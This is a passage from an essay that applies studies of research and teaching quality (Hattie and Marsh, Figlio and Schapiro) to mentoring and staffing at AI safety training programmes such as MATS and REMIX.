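A research supervisor at MATS or REMIX has to help someone choose a question, notice when an experiment is misleading and decide when to give up. None of these studies measured whether students learned these skills. Maastricht's master's tutorials come closest, but they ended in an exam with agreed answers. Given what supervisors do, it is reasonable to expect research experience to matter more in supervision than in a tutorial, but this expectation isn't based on data.

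The studies also compare individuals inside research universities. A lecturer who has never published can still ask the professor next door what has changed in the field, and may teach from a syllabus the professor wrote. A university could therefore benefit from having researchers even if its best researchers taught no better than anyone else. Hattie and Marsh found no relationship between the average research and teaching of 20 departments, but all 20 belonged to one university, so the finding doesn't show how whole universities compare. An AI safety programme with no researchers on its staff may be more isolated than these lecturers unless it brings in outside mentors, as MATS does.

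Teaching also interferes less with research when it is spread out, as it is at universities. A professor who teaches a few hours a week can make up the time by doing less administration, which may be why Hattie and Marsh found so little conflict between the two. A researcher who teaches a bootcamp all day for three weeks can't do that, so her experiments have to wait.

If Figlio and Schapiro are right about why lecturers did better, the ability to replace weak teachers should matter in AI safety too. MATS can decline to invite a mentor back after one bad cohort. A research group with ten employees may have only two or three people who can supervise, and it would find it awkward to stop its chief scientist from supervising if he did it badly.
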